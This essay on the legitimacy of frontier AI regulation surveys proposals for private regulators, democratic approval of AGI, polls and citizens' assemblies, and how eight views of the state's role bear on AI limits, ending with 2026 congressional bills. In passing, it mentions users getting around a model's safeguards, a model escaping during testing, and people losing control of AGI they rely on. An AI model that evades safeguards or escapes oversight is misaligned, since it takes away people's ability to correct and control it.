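Hadfield sees two gaps in current AI governance. One is technical, since companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models and officials have no established science for testing them. The other is democratic, since governments have responded by letting industry decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" to close both gaps. The government would set required outcomes, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license competing private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, and a regulator whose methods failed could lose its license. Similarly, a private body already regulates American stockbrokers under rules that a federal agency must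 approve, though that body has no competitors.

Hadfield's plan leaves the moral decision about acceptable risk to public officials, but those officials must be able to tell whether the private regulators are achieving the required outcomes. They can compare the accident rate of self-driving cars with that of human drivers, but they cannot do the same for rare catastrophes. If a regulator let the yearly chance of a pandemic rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, there would still be about a 95% chance of no pandemic in 50 years.

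Competition among private regulators is also risky when there are only about five frontier developers. A private regulator with two of them as customers would lose half its income if one left for a more lenient rival. Hadfield answers that the regulator would lose all its income if the government revoked its license, and that public regulators are at least as easy for an industry to capture. The threat of losing a license works only if officials can detect leniency before a disaster.

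Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audits would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body neglected its duties, a government commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. It might also make officials reluctant to act, since revoking the license of a body that had certified three out of five developers would expose all three to lawsuits, even if only one had been careless.

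Developers would consent to Ball's system, but future victims of misuse would not, since they could no longer sue the developers. Ball argues that nobody can sue a phone company over a fraud committed by phone, and that regulation handles such harms better than lawsuits. A legislature could consent to the system on the public's behalf. But Ball's commission would mainly review the private bodies' technical competence and would have no broad power to make rules, so these bodies would largely decide how much risk the victims must bear. Ball also considers limiting full protection from lawsuits to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in damage, which would give victims of larger disasters a better chance of compensation.

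### Companies that write their own rules

Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that those who govern through algorithms must pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to govern. A developer with sensible safety rules and a fair appeals process could meet the first two conditions and still lack that authority. Abiri similarly argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, can help justify how Meta uses its power over speech but cannot justify Meta having that power. A company can be more careful than the law requires without a public mandate, but it needs one to decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

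### People in other countries

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and few of them can vote for the legislators who decide what American developers may do. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued that foreigners should have a say in a country's border policy, because democracy requires giving a say to everyone a state coerces, and borders coerce foreigners. His argument is harder to apply to AI, because a weak American law fails to protect a farmer in Kenya from an American company but doesn't coerce him. A broader principle would give a say to everyone a decision affects, but that would let the whole world vote on American interest rates. Limiting the principle to decisions that expose people to a serious risk of death would avoid this result and still cover frontier AI.

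Foreigners could have a say without a vote. Congress could tell regulators to give foreign deaths the same weight as American ones, share their findings with other governments and let those governments challenge an approval. Wellman's account supports at least the first of these measures, since a duty to rescue people extends to those abroad.

An international body could represent foreigners more directly. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed that a global institution is legitimate if it does not contribute to grave injustices, it keeps to its own rules, and no obvious alternative would do better. An agency that inspected data centers everywhere might meet this standard, but it would fail if it quietly excused its founders' laboratories. Buchanan also argues that the agreement of governments is not enough to make an institution legitimate, since many governments abuse the people they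 claim to represent.

Ball sees no path to global AI governance while the United States and China are rivals, and doubts that anyone could enforce it without monitoring AI use worldwide. If Ball is right, national legislatures will keep making decisions for people they do not represent. They therefore have a reason to take particular care with the lives of foreigners, but also with foreigners' access to useful models.

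### Whether democracies should allow human-level AI at all

Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, think that debates about safety rules skip an earlier question. Many developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lazar and Pascal define as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They ask whether a democracy should allow anyone to pursue this goal, and call for a democratic "greenlight" as well as guardrails. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

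1. AGI would profoundly change everyone's life.
2. In a democracy, the people should decide on changes of that size together, at least through their representatives.
3. AGI is not inevitable, so there is something to decide.
4. At present, a few people at a few companies are making the decision.
5. Even if AGI were safe, people would be tempted to let it govern them.
6. They would then fail to keep control of it.
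7. Therefore, companies should not pursue AGI without the public's explicit approval, and the public has a strong reason to withhold it.

Premise 1 is plausible if the developers succeed. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, and a society that required a vote before every transformative invention would have had far fewer of them. Congress could also ban AGI, so one might say that the people's representatives have chosen to allow it. Lazar and Pascal would call this a choice made by default. Their point is fair, but it shows only that legislators ought to debate the question. Democracies usually let people act until a law forbids it, and requiring permission first needs a further justification, such as the danger of the technology or the difficulty of undoing it.

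Lazar and Pascal support premise 3 by pointing out that societies have held back human cloning. But cloning a person offers little profit and no military advantage, whereas if one country gave up AGI, a rival might still build it. Societies can choose to give up AGI, but several governments may have to make that choice together. Premise 4 is mostly true, though investors and government customers also influence the companies.

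Premises 5 and 6 would matter even if every developer were careful. A system that drafted and enforced rules better than people do would be useful to schools, companies and government agencies, and citizens might eventually let it set their priorities too. Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation, which they take to show that people who rely on a machine oversee it poorly when it matters. On this view, an off switch offers no protection if people have stopped thinking about when to use it.

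People can delegate decisions and still govern themselves. For example, elected politicians let central banks set interest rates but can take that power back. So premise 6 depends on the stronger claim that people would lose the ability or the will to take power back from AGI. Nobody has observed this yet, but by the time anyone did, it might be too late to change course.

A majority may let AI run a tax office, but it has no right to give AI power that later voters cannot take back. Mill similarly thought that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

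### What a poll can establish

The public has not given the explicit approval that Lazar and Pascal ask for, and it might well refuse. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported in "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026) that 64% of US adults said so, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly.

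These figures are good evidence that Americans are not content with the present pace of AI. If opinion stays this way, representatives who do nothing owe voters an explanation. But people who think AI is moving too fast might want a ban, a licensing law or only help for displaced workers. The figures don't show what they would give up for any of these, or whether they would still want it after hearing the arguments against it.

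A poll in which most people say AI is developing too fast does not show that it is. Some philosophers defend democracy with a theorem by the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has only a 45% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. Few people have studied catastrophic risk, and those who follow the same news do not judge independently, so the theorem gives little reason to trust such a poll.

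A poll cannot create a duty to obey, because its respondents have made no decision and nobody can hold them to account, whereas voters can remove a legislator whose law turns out badly. A poll also leaves out everyone abroad.

### Whether more people should take part

Some writers want the public to participate directly in decisions about how companies design and use AI. In *Against Democratizing AI*, Himmelreich (2022) objects that this proposal rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. He argues that it also duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it leads to injustice. For instance, if every hospital had to hold public meetings before buying a scheduling program, retired people and paid lobbyists would attend while nurses on night shifts could not. He also calls the proposal morally myopic, and would rather make the agencies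 that carry out policy more democratic.

These are good objections to holding a meeting about every piece of software. They are weaker for frontier AI, because a developer that exposes the public to catastrophic risk does need legitimate authority to do so. Existing institutions are also incomplete, since the United States has no licensing law for frontier models, but an ordinary statute could fix that without any new form of participation.

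Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) address the problem of cost in *Democratic AI is Possible* by proposing that a company or government choose a small representative group by lottery, give its members time and expert advice, and ask them to decide for everyone. They rank such schemes by how much power the group receives. At the lowest level the company decides alone, at the next it asks the group for advice and uses it as it likes, and at higher levels the group's decision binds the company. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative sample of Americans for principles its model should follow. The sample only advised the company, which used a version of the principles to train a research model and later used one clause in training a model it released.

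If such a group's decisions were binding, it would have power over other citizens as well as over the company. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens to defer blindly to people who may know better. Two hundred well-briefed Americans might judge a superintelligence ban more wisely than Congress would, but nobody else chose them or can vote them out. A legislature could meet this objection by commissioning the group's advice, publishing it, and explaining its reasons in a public vote if it decides otherwise.

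## How views of the state's proper role change the verdict

Even a legislature with a good claim to make laws may have no business making some of them. Most people would deny that Congress could tell them which religion to follow, however fair the vote. They agree much less about whether it may tax AI companies to help translators, or forbid machines that imitate human friends. Perhaps, then, nobody can judge an AI limit without first deciding what the state is for. The argument for this dependence thesis runs as follows:

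1. An AI limit is coercion by the state.
2. The state may coerce people only for purposes that are proper to it.
3. People disagree about what those purposes are.
4. Therefore, people will disagree about AI limits even if they agree on all the facts.

Suppose two legislators accept a forecast that a new model would put most American illustrators out of work but harm nobody in any other way. The first thinks the state should protect people's livelihoods, and so has a reason to vote for limiting the model. The second has no reason to, believing that the state should protect only people's rights and that nobody has a right to customers.

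But if the same model could also help someone make a deadly virus, both legislators might vote for the limit. The conclusion is therefore too strong. Different views of the state make disagreement about an AI limit unavoidable only when some people reject the limit's purpose. How often that happens depends on which purposes the main views rule out. Each of the eight views below has many versions, and most people combine several views.

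### Anarchism, the minimal state and classical liberalism

Anarchists think the state has no proper role, because it has no right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) quotes the Russian revolutionary Mikhail Bakunin, who thought every state lets one class dominate another, and the libertarian Gerard Casey, who calls all states "criminal organizations". Anarchism rules out every legal limit on AI, because the state backs them all with force, but it allows other safeguards. Researchers could refuse to build a dangerous model, insurers could refuse to cover it, and people could defend themselves against an attack.

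Anarchists disagree about whether they may ever support what a state does. PhilPapers describes "philosophical" anarchists, who reject the state's authority but may still support some of its activities, such as enforcing the criminal law. If police stopped a company from releasing a model that was about to help spread a virus, a philosophical anarchist could approve without accepting that the police have a special right to rule. She thinks anyone may prevent a massacre, so she would also approve if the neighbors had stopped the company.

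In Robert Nozick's minimal state, officials protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. They could punish AI-assisted fraud and make developers pay for damage. They could also forbid a seriously risky release, as long as the people made safer by the ban compensated those it disadvantaged. They could not tax AI profits to support displaced workers or keep adults away from chatbots they enjoy.

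Defenders of the minimal state disagree about how to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick's state imposes no taxes, even to fund protection. In his view, people have a natural right not to be attacked, but they have to buy protection if they want it. This might work for bodyguards, who can ignore people who haven't paid, but it works badly for AI inspectors. An inspector who prevents a pandemic protects everyone, so many people would leave others to pay. Other defenders of a small state accept taxes for the police and the army, and could fund inspectors the same way.

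Classical liberals give the state a little more to do. Adam Smith, the Scottish economist, listed defense, justice and certain public works that no private investor would find profitable. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, added that the state should act through general rules, because no official can gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) uses Hayek's argument to oppose broad regulation of AI. The argument is persuasive against planning the whole industry, but less so against a rule about one danger, since an official can test whether a model helps people make a virus without knowing how the industry should develop.

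Classical liberals can support liability, laws against particular kinds of misuse and narrow rules to prevent mass death. They would normally reject public ownership and licenses that officials can refuse at their discretion. They disagree about Dean Ball's plan for private bodies that certify developers under a state license. Stout (2026) objects in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that these bodies would need access to companies' systems and the power to suspend certificates, so the plan reorganizes state oversight instead of replacing it. The companies would also pay their own examiners, as borrowers pay credit-rating agencies.

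Stout would rather have providers watch for suspicious use and perhaps check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do with new clients. He also wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible. These measures would interfere with fewer people, but checks on customers would do little about open-weight models or a model that escapes during testing.

### Conservatism

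Conservatives want the state to preserve institutions that have served people well and to repair them gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* traces this outlook to Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who attacked the French revolutionaries for trying to rebuild society from abstract principles. Burke accepted some reform because he thought a state unable to change could not preserve itself. *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind* quotes a similar definition, in which conservatives don't necessarily want to eliminate change but want "to render it safe".

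This outlook favors trial periods, slower releases, protections for children and rules that states or towns can adapt. It rules out grand designs, including a developer's plan to automate most human work and a reformer's plan to put all AI under a new world authority. It also counts against government takeover, because Burkean conservatives trust families, churches and private property more than distant officials.

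Conservatives disagree about whether free markets or an older way of life should come first when the two conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argues that markets depend on rules, and that if the government waits, the damage may be almost impossible to undo. Conti (2026) goes much further in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*. He thinks AI will make society less free and people less virtuous even if it never kills anyone, because machines now have language, which used to set humans apart. He would end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit the spread of systems that imitate human personality and compete with writers and artists.

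Conti may be right that something valuable is at stake. A cautious conservative could still hesitate, because officials would have to use state power in a large and untested way, taking away tools that many people already use and deciding which machine-made songs and stories the public may have.

### Egalitarian liberalism, republicanism, socialism and utilitarianism

Egalitarian liberals such as John Rawls think the state should secure equal basic liberties and a fair distribution of opportunities and wealth. They can support disclosure, audits, licensing and taxes that share the gains from AI. Many would reject a limit that rested only on a disputed ideal of how to live. An egalitarian liberal might dislike machine-made art as much as Conti does and still think the law should not protect people's virtue.

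Some liberals doubt that catastrophic risk should come first. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) says he thinks apocalyptic fears distract the public from harms that governments already know how to address. He blames over-reliance on AI targeting for the American bombing of a school in Iran, and mentions an insurer that allegedly used an error-prone model to deny claims. Other liberals answer that extinction would end everyone's liberties at once. A legislature can deal with both kinds of harm, but it has limited time and staff, so it matters which it takes up first.

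On the republican view, the state's purpose is to protect people from unchecked power, whether companies or officials hold it. Republicans can support licensing with published conditions and a right of appeal, but they would reject informal pressure on developers from officials and a public takeover that left one government in sole control of the technology. Republicans disagree among themselves about how far the state should shape its citizens. Philip Pettit values civic virtue mainly because alert citizens keep power in check. Michael Sandel, an American philosopher, thinks that freedom consists partly in governing oneself together with others, and that the state should cultivate the habits this requires. Someone who agrees with Sandel might limit AI systems that do people's political thinking for them, even if the companies behind those systems were fully accountable.

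Socialists want workers or the public to control the resources on which everyone's living depends, so they are the most willing to support a public takeover. They could accept disclosure or licensing as a temporary measure, but not as a permanent settlement that left private owners in charge. They disagree among themselves about automation. Some want machines to do as much of the work as possible, so that people can share the product and spend their time as they like. Others would slow automation now, because workers who lose their jobs before they own the machines also lose the power to strike.

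Utilitarians think the state should produce as much welfare as possible, so they exclude no measure in advance. They would nationalize every laboratory if that did the most good, and reject even a disclosure rule if it did more harm than good. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill the World’s Next Tech Revolution* argues that regulation can cause deaths by delaying inventions such as self-driving cars, an argument that would also appeal to utilitarians.

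Utilitarians disagree about whom to count. Suppose a ban on superintelligence would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but 100 million people would die because medicine advanced more slowly. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the ban saves 80 million lives on average, fewer than it loses, so it is not justified. If another 100 billion people would be born unless humanity died out, and they count equally, the ban saves more than a billion lives on average.

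Rawls and Nozick disagreed about taxes, but both objected to weighing one person's losses against another's gains. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gains. But when the state burdens one person to benefit another, the person burdened gets nothing in return. As Nozick put it, "There are only individual people". A utilitarian can reply that avoiding a greater loss is a good reason to accept a smaller one, whoever bears them, and that believing this doesn't require imagining society as one large person.

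The table gives each view's usual attitude to the measures. "Depends" means that the attitude varies with the size of the danger and the burden the measure imposes, or that supporters of the view disagree. The anarchism row excludes philosophical anarchists.

| View | Disclosure | Outside audit | Liability | Licensing | Limits on pace | Prohibition | Public takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
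| Anarchism | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Minimal state | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | No |
| Classical liberalism | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | No |
| Conservatism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | No |
| Egalitarian liberalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Republicanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | No |
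| Socialism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Utilitarianism | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

The views differ most about licensing and public takeover. Seven of the eight lead to the same answer on prohibition, even though it provokes the fiercest public arguments. Most of their supporters would want to know how likely superintelligence is to kill people before banning it, and they can't work that out from a theory of the state.

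### Why Dean Ball makes one exception

In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball explains why he opposes nearly all AI regulation but supports rules against catastrophic misuse. (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) Ball calls himself a classical liberal and a conservative, and he describes the state as "a kind of tragic necessity". He opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addictive design and misinformation, as well as pauses, bans and taxes meant to protect jobs. He also dislikes letting juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms, which makes him more hostile to liability than many classical liberals.

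Ball uses "catastrophic risk" to mean extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He excludes the prospect of an AI system that wants to kill or enslave humanity, which he doubts. He gives four reasons for wanting rules against catastrophic misuse. First, mass death and destruction are very bad. Second, defending the nation is one of the main reasons for having a state. Third, a company that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe has too little incentive to prevent one. Fourth, the state will get involved even if libertarians object.

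Ball thinks the fourth reason may be the most important. It leads to an argument addressed to people who distrust the state:

1. Some frontier models could help people cause a catastrophe.
2. National security officials will notice this and try to control the models.
3. If no law defines the officials' role, they may take the technology for themselves and keep it from the public.
4. A law that gives the state a narrow role is more likely to prevent this than a campaign to deny the danger.
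5. Therefore, people who distrust the state should help to write such a law.

Ball's preferred law would place private institutions between the government and the developers. He borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" for rules that do some good and give governments some control, but not too much.

Events support premise 2. Ball's example is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. Another is the government's directive of June 12, 2026, which barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's models after Amazon reported that users could get around the safeguards on one of them. Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture* describes this directive as part of a large increase in federal control over the AI market. The government intervened even though Congress had passed no law on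 frontier AI.

Premise 4 is harder to assess. A narrow law creates an agency, a budget and legal powers, and later officials may stretch them. The Department of War stretched procurement laws to punish Anthropic, and only one of the two courts that reviewed its actions objected, so the record doesn't show that narrow laws reliably restrain officials. But officials who act with no clear law are even harder to challenge. One of Ball's readers doubted that governments could reduce the risk much, because they seldom respond to uncertain dangers until a disaster forces them to. If so, that is a reason to set limits on state power early, since legislators frightened by a disaster are unlikely to write careful ones.

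### A libertarian who wants no rules at all

Mises Wire's *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule* also warns of a state monopoly on AI but rejects Ball's remedy. It describes the state as a criminal organization that lives by theft. The article argues that AI could become one of history's greatest tools of liberation if users, firms and communities each keep their own, but the most efficient instrument of tyranny ever devised if it is "fused with the state".

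The article mainly argues that those who trust the state should bear the burden of proof, because states have starved, bombed and murdered many millions of people, whereas the horrors of anarchy are "wholly conjectural". Any proposal to give officials more power over AI should take this record of killing into account. But the record doesn't show that states are more dangerous than anarchy, because hardly any modern society has lived without a state, and none has done so with technology that could kill millions. The harm that a few people might do with such technology in a stateless society is conjectural only because it is untested.

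Ball and the anarchist also explain the June directive differently. Ball thinks officials act when they see a powerful technology, so the law should restrain them in advance. *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture* blames the developers for inviting the state to favor them by advertising their models as dangerous and themselves as uniquely responsible. It allows that Dario Amodei and others sincerely believe in the danger. But if the models can find and exploit software flaws, security agencies would probably have taken an interest without the advertising.

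An older article, Mises Wire's *Can Government Regulate Artificial Super Intelligence?*, adds that governments could not control a superintelligence. But a company could not control one either, so the claim, if true, is a better argument for preventing anyone from building one than for leaving developers unregulated.

The dispute between Ball and the anarchist fits the dependence thesis well. They share many fears about AI and governments but reach opposite verdicts because only one of them thinks the state has a proper role.

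### Yudkowsky's argument for a worldwide law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also starts from libertarian ideas but ends up supporting a worldwide ban. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, he recalls learning as a boy that all government rests on violence. He still believes this, but now thinks it matters a great deal whether people can foresee the violence and avoid it. A taxpayer knows she will be left alone if she pays, while a bandit's victim can't be sure of that. Yudkowsky admits that predictable laws can still be terribly unjust.

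He decides who should regulate a product by asking whom it endangers. If it endangers only customers who know what they are buying, the matter is normally between them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the world, governments need a treaty. He thinks superintelligence belongs in the last group, because nobody yet knows how to control something much smarter than humanity, and the first failure might leave no one to try again.

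He therefore argues that a ban has to apply everywhere. A country that closed its own data centers would be no safer from a superintelligence built in Iceland. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people. He rejects violence by individuals for the same reason. If someone attacked an executive or a company, others would replace the target, and the attack would turn the public against the cause. Only states acting together could bring all the specialized AI chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision.

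Yudkowsky thinks that if North Korea stole chips, built a secret data center and ignored every warning, other countries should destroy the data center with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He wants treaty members to say so in advance, because wars often start when one government misjudges what another will do. He denies that enforcing a ban requires a world tyranny, noting that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a global dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons.

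The nuclear comparison shows that countries that hate each other can cooperate against a shared danger, but also that their cooperation can fail. By Yudkowsky's own figure, North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs. The world has survived that failure, but if he is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure of the ban.

Yudkowsky's account of lawful force also has a gap, which one reader identified: states can use force unpredictably, and private groups can follow rules. The reader argued that Parliament's cause when it fought King Charles I in the 1640s was legitimate because the king was breaking established norms, not because Parliament was part of the state. Predictability also helps only people who can obey. A family living beside a secret data center could not avoid an airstrike by keeping the law. Yudkowsky could answer that the family would die anyway if the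 project succeeded, but that depends on his prediction about superintelligence, which many people reject.

### How much the dependence thesis explains

Ball and Yudkowsky both start with a presumption against state interference and make an exception to prevent mass death. Nearly every view in the survey makes the same exception. Even strict anarchists accept self-defense, though not a state to organize it. If a limit really would prevent mass death, people who disagree about the state's other purposes can still agree on that limit.

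People who agree on that purpose can still disagree about regulation. A follower of Nozick would ask whether the people a ban disadvantages will be compensated, and a republican would ask who can overrule the regulator. People can also disagree about what serves a shared purpose. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes policymakers who want to remove safety rules so that their country can win the AI race and be secure. He thinks security requires stronger rules, because a race without them endangers every country.

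People can also agree on a rule for different reasons. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies all accept the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. He did not mean a truce that each side would break once it was strong enough. Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorized, where people settle a particular case or rule without settling the deeper theory behind it. A Catholic and an atheist can both vote to punish fraud without discussing why fraud is wrong.

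Agreement on AI limits looks more like the kind Sunstein describes. A conservative might support mandatory tests because she distrusts sudden change, and a socialist because he distrusts private owners. They can pass a law together, but may later disagree about how to interpret it because their reasons differ. Suppose the law lets a regulator block models that pose "serious danger to the public", and a new chatbot leads many teenagers to give up their friends. The conservative may think the law covers the chatbot, but a classical liberal who voted for it to stop biological weapons will not. Legislators can reduce this problem by naming the dangers they have in mind, though some legislators may then withdraw their support.

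Much of the dispute is also about facts rather than the state's proper role. In a comment thread on Hyperdimensional, Ball explained why he doubts that AI will cause human extinction to a reader he addressed as "Congressman Beyer", the name of one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors. He thinks researchers have made more progress than many expected in getting AI systems to behave as intended. He also expects companies to keep their data from one another, so no single system will know everything. And he believes greater intelligence is extremely useful but limited in what it can achieve. He concedes that an AI might design a biological weapon able to wipe out humanity, and wants strong defenses against that.

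Other critics also dispute Yudkowsky's predictions. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calls his thesis an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. According to a review in Lawfare, the thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions. Ball's second reason, that the state exists partly for defense, would give him grounds to support a ban if he came to share Yudkowsky's predictions.

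The dependence thesis is about people who agree on the facts, so factual disagreement doesn't refute it, but such disagreement does mean the thesis explains less of the actual debate than it seems to. Disagreement about the facts can also be hard to separate from disagreement about the state. Ball accuses many libertarians of denying catastrophic risk because they fear what the state would do about it, and Yudkowsky suspects opponents of regulation of something similar. One way to tell the two apart is to ask people what they would support if the evidence went against them. Someone who would oppose every AI limit even if extinction were likely disagrees with Yudkowsky about the state, whatever they say about the evidence.

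### What cross-party support can show

The federal bills of 2026 offer some evidence that people with different politics can agree. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their evaluation bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representatives from both parties also proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. The same month, a letter to the Senate, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding federal safety standards. Its signers ranged from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, to Demand Progress Action, a progressive group.

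The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act give different reasons for it, as one would expect if people can agree on a rule without agreeing on a theory. In the announcement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, speaks of protecting Americans from unchecked AI and of a minimum that states can exceed. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework", and says that the bill gives them clear rules and leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

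Opposition crosses party lines too. In June, a safety group complained that a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, warned Congress not to "smother American innovation", and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a fairly mild transparency bill from a Republican in Utah, as Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports. Neither Trump's objection nor Johnson's requires an unusual view of what the state is for, since Trump disputes the facts and Johnson mainly worries that regulation would hold back innovation.

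But party membership is a poor guide to a person's view of the state. Maloy praises a bill because it lets states add their own rules, while another Republican, Jay Obernolte, sponsored the July version of FRONTIER partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Conti notes that Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist, both support partial nationalization of AI companies. Cross-party backing therefore shows that members of different parties can agree, but it is weaker evidence that egalitarians, conservatives and libertarians can.

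Politicians choose their words for their voters, so their statements are uncertain evidence of their reasons. The sponsors are also a small part of Congress, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Solender observes that the parties now tend to cooperate mainly in crises, so support that came from a frightening summer may fade if the next summer is quiet.

Broad support would not prove that a limit was right, either. In March 1942, Congress made it a crime to defy the military orders removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The law passed with support from both parties and hardly any debate.
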